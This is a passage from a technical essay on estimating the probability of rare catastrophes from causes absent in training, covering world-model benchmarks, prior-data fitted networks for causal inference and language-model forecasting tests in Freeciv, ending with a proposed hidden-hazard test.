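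A tester who had the distributions still could not read the probability of harm directly from them, because WARC predicts each cell separately. Suppose a piece covers 16 cells, and the model gives each a 10% chance of turning into background. The piece has a 10% chance of vanishing if all the cells change together, but a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance if they change independently. The model's output is consistent with both cases, but the guard needs to distinguish them.

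A simpler approach would be to give the model an extra output for the probability of a defined event, such as losing the game on the next move. In a deterministic game, a given move either loses or it doesn't, so the tester would have to compare the model's estimate with how often such a move loses across games that look the same up to that point. With only 25 public games, that frequency would be far too rough to check an estimate of 0.002, so the tester would need to generate thousands more.

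### AutumnBench

AutumnBench tests a different part of the problem, noticing that the rules have changed. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built it from 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each. A person or an AI system first explores a world for as long as they like, without a score and with the option to restart at any time, and then faces a modified version of it. In one task they fill in hidden parts of the last frame, and in another they plan how to reach a target arrangement.

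The third task is the closest to a held-out mechanism. The researchers change how the world works, and the participant has to report when the world first departs from the old rules. Participants know in advance to look for a change, but not what it will be. An owner who switches on a new rule for the test could give the same kind of warning without revealing the rule.

Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did substantially better than five leading AI models of the time. They attributed the gap to differences in how the two groups explored and how they revised their beliefs. However, a participant who knows the old rules well and pays attention can spot a change without having thought it likely or having any idea what it would be. This ability helps a guard only if a harmless sign of the new rule comes before the disaster.

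### First contact for people and language models

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test in which 458 members of the public played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, however, people succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%.

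At games with unfamiliar rules, language models went from almost complete failure to better than typical human play within a few months. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their games and found that the models often mistook a new game for an old one. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade classic Breakout, and wasted moves by acting confidently on expectations about rules it had never seen in action.

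By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. It also wrote the rules in a compact notation of its own, rather like the program-written models in the last section. Its successor, GPT-6.2, reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's results list.

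These scores reward learning during play. A player can try something, see what happens and adjust, and a mistake adds only the moves needed to recover from it. A player that loses once, restarts and then plays well can still get a high score. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result therefore shows that current models can learn unfamiliar rules very efficiently, but it doesn't measure what they predicted before the first move. WARC is a far weaker player, scoring only 0.20 out of 100 on hidden games when combined with a program that tries the moves with the most novel predicted results. It is still easier to use in a holdout test, because the researchers know every game it trained on.

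The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle with common kinds of rules, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this would fit training on similar puzzles, though the benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. If Opus 5 did train on such puzzles, it may have seen similar rules many times, even though it had no experience with them in the game itself.

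## Networks trained on families of synthetic causal worlds

The game studies had too few worlds to check an estimate as small as 0.002. Other researchers avoid this shortage by writing a program that generates small causal worlds at random and training a network on millions of them. The network learns a general method for making predictions from a record, which it can then apply to records from worlds it has never trained on.

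### How the training works

This is called *amortized inference*: training a network on many simulated datasets so that it outputs an approximate Bayesian answer for a new dataset in one pass. For dams, an owner would proceed as follows:

1. Draw a world from the prior over worlds. Some worlds contain the erosion rule and others don't.
2. Run the world for some number of years and save the record.
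3. Run it for one more year, perhaps after an action such as chaining the gate shut, and withhold the outcome.
4. Give the network the record and the action, and ask for the probability of each outcome.
5. Score the answer with the logarithmic score and adjust the network's weights slightly to improve it.
6. Start again with a new world, and repeat this millions of times.

After training, the weights stay fixed. Ordinary Bayesian software repeats a long calculation for every new dataset, whereas here most of the computation happens once, during training. In 2022, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced networks that work this way, called *prior-data fitted networks*, or PFNs. The best known is TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in a column of a table from the other entries.

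### Why the result is Bayesian

Nobody gives the network Bayes' rule. It follows from the score. Take all the training worlds that happened to produce the same record, and let m be the share of them in which the dam is lost the next year. If the network answers p for that record, its average loss on those worlds is

−m ln p − (1 − m) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives m/p = (1 − m)/(1 − p), so the best answer is p = m. The owner drew the worlds from the prior and we kept only those that produced this record, so each kind of world appears among them in proportion to its posterior probability. The share m is therefore the posterior-weighted average of the worlds' probabilities of disaster, which is the Bayesian prediction.

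The same holds when there are more than two possible outcomes. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for the effects of actions. They stress that it holds on average over the synthetic worlds and does not mean the data are enough to determine every effect.

Two long records are almost never identical, so the network has to generalize between similar ones. It also has few examples of rare disasters to learn from. If an owner trains it on a million dam worlds, half of them with erosion, erosion will strike just after 1,000 clean years in only about 135 of them. The resulting estimate is centered on the right rate, 0.00024, but has a random error of about 9%. An owner who knows each world's true probability can train the network on that instead of on the outcome. The best answer is the same, and the error falls to about 0.4%.

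### What happens when the prior leaves a cause out

Suppose that no training world contains erosion or any other way to lose the dam without overtopping. The share m for such a loss is then zero for every record, so an ideal learner gives the loss a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

A real network usually can't output exactly zero, so it gives some small number that may mean very little. In the simplest case, a single adjustable output is trained by plain gradient descent on cases where the event never happens. The probability then falls roughly as one divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. With a step size of 0.001, it is about 0.001 after a million steps and 0.0001 after ten million. The first figure happens to equal one of the reference answers for the dam, but it only reflects how long the training ran.

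A record in which erosion has already destroyed a dam causes a different problem. That record has a probability of zero in every world in the prior, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Training has never constrained the network's answer to such a record, so the answer depends on the network's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that come from its design and the way it was trained.

Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, contrast this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that samples from the posterior separately for each dataset. If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. A network given data unlike its simulations can return an answer that differs from that posterior and may not match any coherent Bayesian update.

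### Three networks and their priors

Do-PFN is a network with 7.3 million parameters that predicts the effect of a yes-or-no action from observational data alone. Its prior consists of random causal graphs with up to ten variables. Each variable is a function of a weighted sum of its direct causes, plus independent noise. The function is a square, an S-shaped curve, or a straight line cut off at zero.

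Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets. It did about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph. A network trained on the same prior, but only to predict what happens without intervention, did much worse at predicting the effects of actions, so training on simulated interventions was important. However, these tests mostly used the same kinds of equations as the prior. Two other tests used real datasets, but the "true" effects came from models fitted to an agreed causal graph.

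*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalFM, which restricts each prior to worlds where the effect can be calculated from observational data. The paper also describes CausalPFN, a network by Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues that uses one such restriction throughout.

| Network | Worlds in the prior | Examples of what the prior leaves out |
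|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Random graphs of up to ten variables, including some with hidden common causes | Feedback loops and outcomes that are strictly yes or no |
| CausalPFN | Worlds where the data include every common cause of the action and the outcome | Hidden common causes |
| CausalFM | Worlds that fit one chosen setting, such as an action that works only through a measured intermediate step | Worlds that break the assumptions of that setting |

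Ma and colleagues object that Do-PFN's posterior may never converge on the true effect, however much data it gets, because its prior contains worlds that can't be distinguished using observational data. They want the user to supply assumptions that rule those worlds out. Robertson and colleagues regard the remaining uncertainty as correct. When a hidden common cause made the effect impossible to determine, Do-PFN gave wide ranges that contained the true effect about as often as they should.

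If the user knows that an assumption holds, a narrower prior makes better use of the data. For a guard, a wrong assumption is more dangerous than a wide range, because the prior then excludes worlds where the assumption is false.

### Data from outside the prior

A matching prior can greatly improve results. Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*, used TabPFN to work out which variables cause which. TabPFN scores how well each possible set of causes predicts a variable, and a separate search looks for the graph with the best total score. With 250 observations of five variables, no wrong graph scored better than the right one. When the researchers instead trained ordinary networks on each dataset, an average of 55 wrong graphs scored better than the right one.

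They then compared the whole method with two standard ones, PC and DCDI, on four kinds of data. The table gives the number of errors in the causal links, so lower is better.

| Data | TabPFN method | PC | DCDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 variables | 1.44 | 18.40 | 17.30 |
| Synthetic, 30 variables | 17.52 | 59.80 | 38.90 |
| Simulated gene regulation | 31.56 | 30.90 | 29.10 |
| A physical laboratory device, 20 variables | 44 | 38 | 49 |

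The large advantage disappeared on the gene simulator, whose equations come from biologists, and on the physical device. Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's prior resembles their synthetic data but not the other two systems. The physical test used only one graph, so the ranking there is uncertain. The experiment measured whether the method found the right links, not whether it could estimate the probability of an event. Still, it suggests that a good result on worlds from the training generator is weak evidence of how a method will perform on worlds from another source.

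### Biases that nobody chose

A prior can contain every relevant world and still give some of them too little weight. If operators usually open a spillway during storms, dams with open spillways will suffer more damage than others, even if opening the spillway protects them. The storm is a confounder because it leads to both the open spillways and the damage, which distorts the comparison.

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured how much confounding the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM contain. For each network, they drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows and subtracted the simple difference between treated and untreated cases from the true effect. The results clustered near zero. A network trained on such worlds will tend to give estimates close to the simple difference, and this *prior-induced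 confounding bias* may disappear very slowly as data accumulate, or not at all.

The designers made confounding weak by accident. When a program draws one random function for who gets the action and another for the outcome, the two seldom depend strongly on the same variables. The rate of catastrophes could also be unintended, because the program that generates the worlds determines how often they end in disaster, and its author may never have checked. Before training, an owner should sample worlds from the prior and count the disasters.

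Melnychuk and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the network. It weights each of the network's errors on the recorded outcomes by one over the probability that the case would get the action it did. If operators had a 10% chance of opening the spillway in certain conditions and did open it, the error in that case counts ten times. The correction then uses the weighted errors to adjust the estimated effect.

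The correction works only if every action has some chance of occurring in every condition. If nobody ever chains the gate shut in a wet year, the weight is one divided by zero. Probabilities near zero also cause problems. In the experiments, a measure of the remaining error fell as the datasets grew but rose again above about 5,000 rows, apparently because TabPFN misjudged action probabilities near 0 and 1.

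### A network that outputs bounds

When data can't determine an effect, a network can estimate the range of possible effects. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained one to do this. The user supplies a dataset, an action and a number Γ that limits how strongly a hidden common cause may be linked to the choice of action. The network estimates the lowest and highest average outcome compatible with all three, and a larger Γ gives a wider range.

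One could instead use an ordinary PFN to produce a probability distribution over the effect and take the middle 95% of it. Javurek and colleagues reject this because even unlimited data would reveal only the two ends of the range. The prior alone determines how the network spreads probability between them.

This separation is useful to a guard, which could report the bounds alongside its single estimate and show how much of that estimate comes from the prior. But someone still has to choose Γ. Like the correction by Melnychuk and colleagues, the method can't help estimate the effect of chaining the gate in a wet year if the record has no wet year with the gate shut.

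### Detecting unfamiliar data

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured how badly a network can fail when its training simulator omits something. Their network inferred features of human decision-making, such as how quickly people take in information, from reaction times. The researchers replaced 10% of the reaction times with very fast guesses, which the simulator did not produce.

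They compared the network's posterior with an MCMC posterior from the same incomplete model, to measure how far the network departed from Bayes' rule separately from any error in the model. The median distance between the two posteriors, which is zero when they agree, rose from 0.25 to 2.66 when very fast responses were added, but only to 0.55 when the added responses were very slow.

To detect such failures, Schmitt and colleagues examined the few summary numbers into which the network first compresses each dataset. They trained the network so that the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve, then checked whether the summaries of new data follow it too. In one test, a network was trained to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. Its typical error was 0.11 on those digits and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the digits 5 to 9, and the check clearly separated each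 new digit from the familiar ones.

The check can miss changes that the summaries don't capture. In a simpler problem, two summary numbers were enough for the network to do its task, but the check missed some changes to the noise in the data. With four numbers, the check caught them, but the network's estimates on the altered data became less accurate.

Another test used a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. Each altered version of the model lacked something that the training model had, such as the part that represents public-health interventions. The check flagged between 63% and nearly 100% of single time series from the altered versions, and almost every group of five. A held-out mechanism is the reverse case, in which the test world has something that training lacked.

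That difference is crucial for a cause that has never acted. Until erosion leaves a trace, the record's summaries are ordinary, so no check of this kind can give a warning.

### Repairs

Kühmichel and colleagues list several ways to make these networks more robust. One is to add random outliers to the training simulations, though this makes the networks somewhat less accurate on ordinary data. Another is to correct the network's posterior afterwards by reweighting samples from it, if the probability of the data under the model can be calculated.

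O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead learn the gap between simulator and reality from a set of real observations. Their method adds an error model to the simulator's output, fits that model to the observations, and trains the network on the corrected simulations. The observations don't need to be labeled with the true values of the quantities being inferred.

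Both error models in the study add bell-shaped noise. Its spread is constant in one model and depends on the simulator's settings in the other. O'Callaghan and colleagues say that the repair works when the chosen kind of error can explain the gap. Extra noise could account for an inaccurate rain gauge, for example, but a rare way for a dam to fail is a different kind of gap. And if erosion hasn't affected any of the real observations, its effects can't be learned from them.

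### When diverse training generalizes further

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a new task from examples in their input. Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that the number of training tasks affects whether a transformer can learn new tasks from the same distribution this way. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated when transformers can also learn tasks from outside that distribution.

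Each of their tasks was a linear function of ten inputs, with ten weights that we can picture as a direction, or a point on a ten-dimensional sphere. The researchers trained the network only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on all directions. An angle of 180° includes the whole sphere. The network saw up to 50 examples of each function and had to predict the next value.

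An ideal Bayesian with the training prior would never choose a direction outside the training region, so the best it could do on a task outside is pick the nearest direction inside. Transformers trained on angles up to about 120° did well inside the region and badly outside it, but those trained on wider ranges did well everywhere. Adding noise to the examples raised the threshold to about 135°. The networks that succeeded outside their training distribution therefore did so by departing from the Bayesian solution.

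The thresholds for full generalization cover nearly the whole sphere, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. A region with an angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions, and one with an angle of 135° covers more than 99%. Some improvement over the ideal Bayesian began at about 45°, which covers less than 1% of the sphere.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the angle of the training region and using between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks fitted only those tasks. Networks trained on more tasks also learned new ones inside the region, but only networks with both enough tasks and a wide enough angle succeeded outside it. Given only a few examples, the narrowly trained networks were more accurate on their own kind of task than ordinary least squares, a general method. The broadly trained networks lacked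 this advantage and performed much like ordinary least squares.

Every task in the main experiment was linear, so an outside task had new weights but the same kind of rule. Similar transitions appeared in some nonlinear problems. But success was measured by squared error, and nobody has shown a comparable threshold for estimating the probability of a disaster with a new cause. It is also unclear how to define an angle between two physical causes, such as erosion and an earthquake.

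### Withholding one family of failures

An owner could test this by training the network on worlds with many kinds of hidden failure and withholding one kind. The network can't give a sensible probability for erosion specifically if no training world includes it, but it can estimate how likely the dam is to be lost next year through a cause that isn't on the list of known ones.

*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) describes a network, built for factory data, that estimates an effect, the probability that the effect is zero, and the probability that the data can determine the effect. In part of the training data, each world is labelled with its causal structure, such as a direct effect, a feedback loop, or an apparent effect due entirely to a common cause. The probability of a zero effect had a Brier score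 of 0.04. Talupula and Sharma call these outputs learned heuristics without formal guarantees. An owner could train a similar output for unlisted causes.

Suppose the owner writes ten families of hidden failure, including erosion, earthquakes and landslides into the reservoir. The owner withholds erosion and uses the other nine in training. Every world comes with a list of known causes, such as overtopping. In 30% of training worlds, one of the nine families is also active but unlisted, and it destroys the dam with probability 0.002 a year.

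After 1,000 clean years, the same update as before lowers the probability that such a cause exists from 0.3 to about 0.055, so the right estimate for the next year is 0.00011. A well-trained network would give that answer for the nine training families. If no family's cause leaves a sign before it strikes, a clean record from a world with erosion looks the same as one from any other world, and the network gives 0.00011 there too.

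That answer is right if unlisted erosion acts in 30% of the test worlds. If the owner puts it in 60% of them, the right answer is 0.00034, three times the network's estimate. The network has learned nothing about erosion itself, only how often a list of causes turns out to be incomplete, which we could call a *rate of surprise*. The owner's choices determine that rate, so using the estimate for real dams would require evidence about how often real lists are incomplete.

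The test is more informative if some failures have warning signs. A network might learn from nine families that small unexplained changes tend to precede an unlisted failure, and apply this to cloudy water below the dam. The owner can compare the network's score on the withheld family with that of a simple rule that uses only the rate of surprise and the length of the record. If the network does no better, it has found no signs that transfer to that family.

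The effect of an action is harder to estimate. Suppose raising the reservoir doubles the yearly risk for three of the nine training families and doesn't affect the other six. If all nine are equally common, the network learns that raising the reservoir increases the risk of an unlisted failure by a third, which adds about 0.29 to the log-odds. For erosion, raising the reservoir actually doubles the risk, which adds about 0.69. A guard that blocks actions adding more than 0.5 would allow this one when it should block it, even though the network's average was correct.

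The owner should also repeat the experiment ten times, withholding a different family each time. Even a million training worlds contain only nine kinds of failure, so they provide little evidence of how much one kind differs from another. The spread of the ten results gives a rough idea of that variation.

### How the grouping changes the answer

These results depend on what the owner counts as a family. Suppose there are two kinds of erosion, one through the dam and one through the ground beneath it. If they are separate families, the owner can withhold the first and leave the second in training. The network may then learn most of what it needs to know about the first from the second, much as the weather models learned about Atlantic storms from Pacific ones. If they are a single family, the owner withholds both, which makes the test harder.

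Grouping also affects the rate of surprise. Suppose the owner has twelve mechanisms and gives each family a 10% chance of acting, independently of the others. If each mechanism is its own family, the chance that at least one acts is 72%. If the owner merges them into three families, it is 27%. Although the mechanisms are the same, a network trained on the ungrouped worlds will start from a much higher estimate than one trained on the grouped worlds.

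No dataset determines the right grouping for causes that have never acted. The owner can use the list of rules from the earlier novelty test to make sure that no training family shares the withheld family's crucial link, but whether two rules count as the same still depends on how finely the owner divides the mechanism. A reasonable precaution is to choose several groupings before training and report the network's estimate under each. If the estimates differ by more than the guard's threshold allows, the decision to block or allow an action depends on the choice of grouping.

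## Language models forecasting simulated civilisations

A general-purpose language model can take a description of almost any world and give a probability for almost any event in it, whereas the networks in the last section only accept records in the format they trained on. Two benchmarks from 2026 test language models' forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game lasting hundreds of turns in which civilisations found cities, research technologies, trade and fight.

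### Forecasts from turn 60

For the first benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used 11 games that computer players had played to turn 60, and converted the state of each game into a report. A typical report has about 300 lines of text and six maps, and covers each civilisation's cities, technologies, treasury and history. A language model reads the report and forecasts the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and 2,310 questions about quantities. For each quantity, the model gives five levels, chosen so that there should be a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the lowest level and a 10% chance that it falls above the highest.

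The nine models with complete results had average Brier scores ranging from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The nine models together averaged 0.205 at a horizon of 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, the longest horizon, where they would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Misreading the reports can't explain this, because the models made very few errors on questions about turn 60 itself.

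The forecasts of quantities had a more serious problem. At 180 to 210 turns, about half of the treasuries ended below the models' 10th percentile, when only 10% should have. The exact share is uncertain because there were only 11 games. Large falls are normal in this game. A companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), reports that the treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of worlds. So the models badly underestimated a common event, and rare ones may be harder still. The forecasts also don't go below the 10th percentile, so they don't show what probability a model would give to a collapse that happens once in 500 games.

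### When growth breaks off

Merrill and colleagues compared 28 models using a general index of capability. They scored forecasts of quantities with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. More capable models did better at 30 turns (rank correlation +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42). When the researchers used the same forecasts to calculate the probability of exceeding a single middling value, more capable models again did better (+0.50).

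The two scores disagree because CRPS also depends on how far a forecast misses. More capable models followed the early growth more closely and raised the top of their range. This made the top level more accurate as a 10% limit, but when growth broke off, the forecast could be too high by an enormous amount. The bottom of the range is more relevant to catastrophes, and more capable models were no better at allowing for a collapse. The correlation between capability and the share of outcomes below the lowest level was +0.01.

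In another experiment, the researchers came close to withholding a cause. They simulated 50 epidemics and showed the models only the first 60 days, as unlabelled numbers. Public-health measures began between day 70 and day 149, so their effects never appeared in the data shown. More capable models again had worse CRPS (correlation −0.62). When growth was linear and then dropped, more capable models had better CRPS (+0.61), so a sudden drop alone doesn't cause the worse scores.

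Earlier sections recommended warning a model that the rules may change, but these results suggest that a vague warning may do little. Merrill and colleagues added the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" to forecasts based on real data. It made no real difference for COVID-19 cases or hyperinflation, and helped somewhat with house prices. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but naming the episode did nothing for hyperinflation, even though models asked directly about these episodes recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but apparently gave that possibility almost no weight. It followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

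### CivWorldBench

The second benchmark, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), is larger and uses newer models. It consists of 475 generated Freeciv worlds, each with 3 to 10 civilisations, and four chosen moments in each world. The language model reads three successive reports and a summary of the events between them. It then forecasts quantities and events, infers hidden settings that the simulator has recorded, and predicts the effects of changes to the game.

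Li and colleagues left rare events out of the event questions, keeping only kinds of event that happened between 10% and 90% of the time. They printed the overall frequency in each question, so a model could start from the right frequency and adjust it. The best model, Kimi K3, had a Brier score 0.025 lower (better) than a baseline that repeated the printed frequency or, for questions about which civilisation would lead, named the current leader. They estimate that a forecaster who knew the full state of the game could score about 0.108 lower than the baseline.

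### Real changes and placebos

In both benchmarks, the researchers tested interventions by copying a saved game, editing the copy and running it forward. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models' forecasts were more accurate, on average, when the models were told about the change. In a check with Claude Opus 4.5, adding a condition with no content barely changed the Brier score (0.165 with it, 0.169 without).

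Li and colleagues used a harder kind of placebo, an edit too small or irrelevant to matter. For example, the real edit might raise a civilisation's aggression setting by 90 points and the placebo by 3. From each saved game they ran an unedited version, a repeat of it to check the replay, a version with the real edit and one with the placebo. The eleven kinds of edit included changes to the frequency of disasters.

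Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effect correctly more than half the time, with the best at 65%. They did much worse on its size, which the researchers score as

capture = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ|actual effect|.

Predicting no effect scores 0. If an edit adds 10 units to a city's population and the model predicts an increase of 25, the score is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. All eleven models scored below zero in the standard worlds, from −0.65 to −0.08, so they would have done better by predicting no effect. Even among forecasts with the right direction, 17% to 35% were more than twice the actual size, depending on the model.

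Some of this error is unavoidable. An edit can change the order in which the game uses its random numbers, so two copies may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The researchers estimate that this limits the best possible score to about 0.39. But this randomness can't explain scores below zero or the models' response to placebos. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts moved by an average of 0.17 for both real edits and placebos, in the benchmark's standardised units. Claude Opus 5's moved by 0.07 for real edits and 0.06 for placebos.

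The two placebo tests suggest that models can detect whether something has changed but are poor at estimating how much the change matters. A guard needs to estimate this well, because if a trivial action moves its estimate as much as a serious one, no threshold will separate the two.

### An advised player

Li and colleagues also had language models advise an AI player running one of the civilisations. In one game, the player had nine cities and an enemy nearby, and it planned to abandon two undefended cities because a calculator had put their probability of loss at 1. Claude Opus 5 pointed out that this was the probability of losing a city *if the enemy attacked it*, and that the probability of an attack was lower. The player had treated one link of a catastrophe pathway as the whole pathway. After the advice, it moved a defender to one of the cities and bought another defender elsewhere.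 It kept an average of 3.75 cities over four runs, compared with 1.75 under the old plan.

Opus 5's own forecast was still far too optimistic. It gave the old plan a 10% chance of a final score below 132, but all four runs ended between 83 and 111. The researchers chose this case because the advice had helped, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. In a second case, GPT-5.6 Sol put the chance of losing any city at 7% but recommended more defences and higher taxes. No city fell with or without these changes, which lowered the final score by 8 points.

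### Changed rules and hidden disaster rates

Of the 475 worlds, 250 have changed conditions. Some use different rules, with other units, buildings and technologies, and the worlds also vary in map size, the skill of the computer players and whether civilisations play in teams. The table compares these worlds with the standard ones. A forecast that only extends the trend scores 0, and the estimated maximum score is 0.68. The last row gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and calculation tools.

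| Model | Forecasting score, standard / changed | Right direction, standard / changed | Capture, standard / changed | Right disaster range, standard / changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 65% / 59% | −0.08 / −0.10 | 71% / 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 / 0.29 | 63% / 69% | −0.60 / −0.24 | 73% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.19 / 0.21 | 64% / 59% | −0.58 / −0.69 | 68% / 67% |
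| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 / 0.13 | 64% / 59% | −0.61 / −0.61 | 65% / 62% |
| Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 / 0.37 | 76% / 65% | +0.13 / +0.06 | 77% / 72% |

The changes made surprisingly little difference, but this isn't good evidence that the models can handle unseen rules. None of the models had trained on the standard worlds for this test, so the changed worlds were not necessarily less familiar. The alternative rules are also a public part of Freeciv, and the reports name the set in use.

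The last column covers disasters such as fires, floods and plagues, which strike cities at random. A hidden setting controls how often they happen, and the model has to place that setting in one of three ranges. Judging by the averages in the paper, always choosing the most common range would be right at most about 58% of the time. The eleven models were right 42% to 73% of the time in the standard worlds and 40% to 67% in the changed ones. A simple statistical classifier that counted disasters per city per turn reached 79% and 72% respectively.

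Of the tasks in the two benchmarks, this one is closest to estimating the erosion rate. Li and colleagues ask about disasters even when the record shows few or none, so a model may have to estimate the rate of disasters from a record that contains none. But they report a single accuracy figure for all records combined, and they ask for a range rather than a probability. The models also already know that fires and floods exist.

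Newer models are doing better on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-6 Astra, tested on a smaller sample, scored 36.6 overall, compared with 29.5 for Opus 5 and 51.2 for Sol with the manual and tools. The estimated ceiling is 100.

### Repeated futures from one saved state

Most of the scores above compare a forecast with a single outcome. A simulator's owner can also estimate the probability of a war by loading the same saved game many times, with a new random seed each time, and counting how often war follows. With more reruns, the share in which war follows approaches the true probability given the saved state. Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against this share in future work.

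Li and colleagues ran eight new futures from each of 92 saved states and added an earlier rerun, giving nine per state. They used these to estimate how well anyone could forecast, since even someone who knows everything about the present can't know the random numbers to come. They also found that computer players reconsider their form of government when a saved game loads, so reruns can differ systematically from the uninterrupted game. The reference answer and any test outcomes should therefore both come from reloaded games.

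Nine futures are enough to tell a likely event from an unlikely one, but too few to estimate the probability of a rare one. If an event has a probability of 0.002, there is a 98% chance that none of the nine will contain it. If one does, the estimate is 1/9, about 55 times too high. It takes about 1,500 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. A standard error of 10% requires 50,000 reruns, as calculated earlier, which is about seven times the 7,104 branches in Li and colleagues' entire benchmark.

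If the owner has written the rule that starts the disaster, they can estimate its probability with fewer reruns. Suppose a hazard strikes with a known probability of 0.004 and, when it strikes, brings down the civilisation about half the time. The owner can trigger it in every rerun, at a turn drawn from the distribution of strike times, and count how often the civilisation falls. About 100 reruns give the probability that a strike brings down the civilisation, with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Multiplying that by 0.004 gives the probability of the catastrophe. This works as long as the probability of a strike doesn't depend on how the game unfolds. If it does, the owner also has to estimate that probability from ordinary runs.

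### Adding a disaster that nobody has read about

Neither benchmark removes a cause of disaster from what the model knows. Freeciv's rules are public, and language models have probably learned about them in training, so hiding them from the reports would not be enough. The owner needs to add a new rule.

The game makes this fairly easy. Freeciv's *game.ruleset*, a text file, allows up to ten types of disaster, each with its own conditions, frequency and effects. An owner can copy the file, edit it and tell the server to use the new version. In Freeciv's *Civ2Civ3 Earth ruleset*, for example, a nuclear accident can happen only in a city with a nuclear plant, where it reduces the population and spreads fallout. The probability that a disaster strikes a given city in a given turn is

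frequency × disaster setting / 1,000,000.

With a frequency of 1 and a setting of 10, this is one in 100,000. A civilisation with ten cities that all meet the conditions then has a 0.002 chance of at least one strike over 20 turns.

The standard effects are too mild for a catastrophe, since most remove only one building, some stored food or one point of population from a city. For something worse, the owner could write a script that destroys half of a civilisation's cities whenever the new hazard strikes. According to a comment in Freeciv's *default.lua* (2007), a set of rules can include its own scripts, and according to the Freeciv Wiki, server scripts can change the state of the game directly.

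A test could then run as follows:

1. Invent a hazard that appears in no public version of the game, and define the catastrophe, such as losing at least half of all cities within 20 turns.
2. Put the hazard in half of the test worlds. Tell the model that half of the worlds contain one hazard missing from the published rules, and state how often such hazards strike.
3. Give the model records of other games, played with the hazard switched off.
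4. Ask directly for the probability of the catastrophe, with and without some action.
5. Calculate the reference answer from the known strike rate and from reruns in which the owner triggers the hazard.
6. Repeat the test with records in which the hazard strikes often, to check that the model can learn it from examples.

Nobody can control the training data of a language model that is already finished, and the third and sixth steps make up for this. Li and colleagues have already tried something similar, without a hidden hazard. They gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next records of three complete games, which it condensed into notes. Its forecasting score rose from 0.268 to 0.354 with the notes, whereas a summary of the general rules didn't help. So a language model can learn about this game from records in its prompt.

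If the hazard has a 0.002 chance of striking every 20 turns, 60 turns without a strike lower the probability that it exists only from 0.5 to about 0.4985. In the reference answer, the hazard therefore adds about 0.001 to the probability of catastrophe over the next 20 turns, and nearly all of that figure comes from what the owner told the model. But civilisations also lose cities in wars. If war alone causes the same loss 5% of the time, the hazard hardly changes the total, and a model that ignores it will score almost as well as one that accounts for it. The owner should choose a kind of loss that ordinary play almost never produces, or ask separately about losses from unlisted causes.

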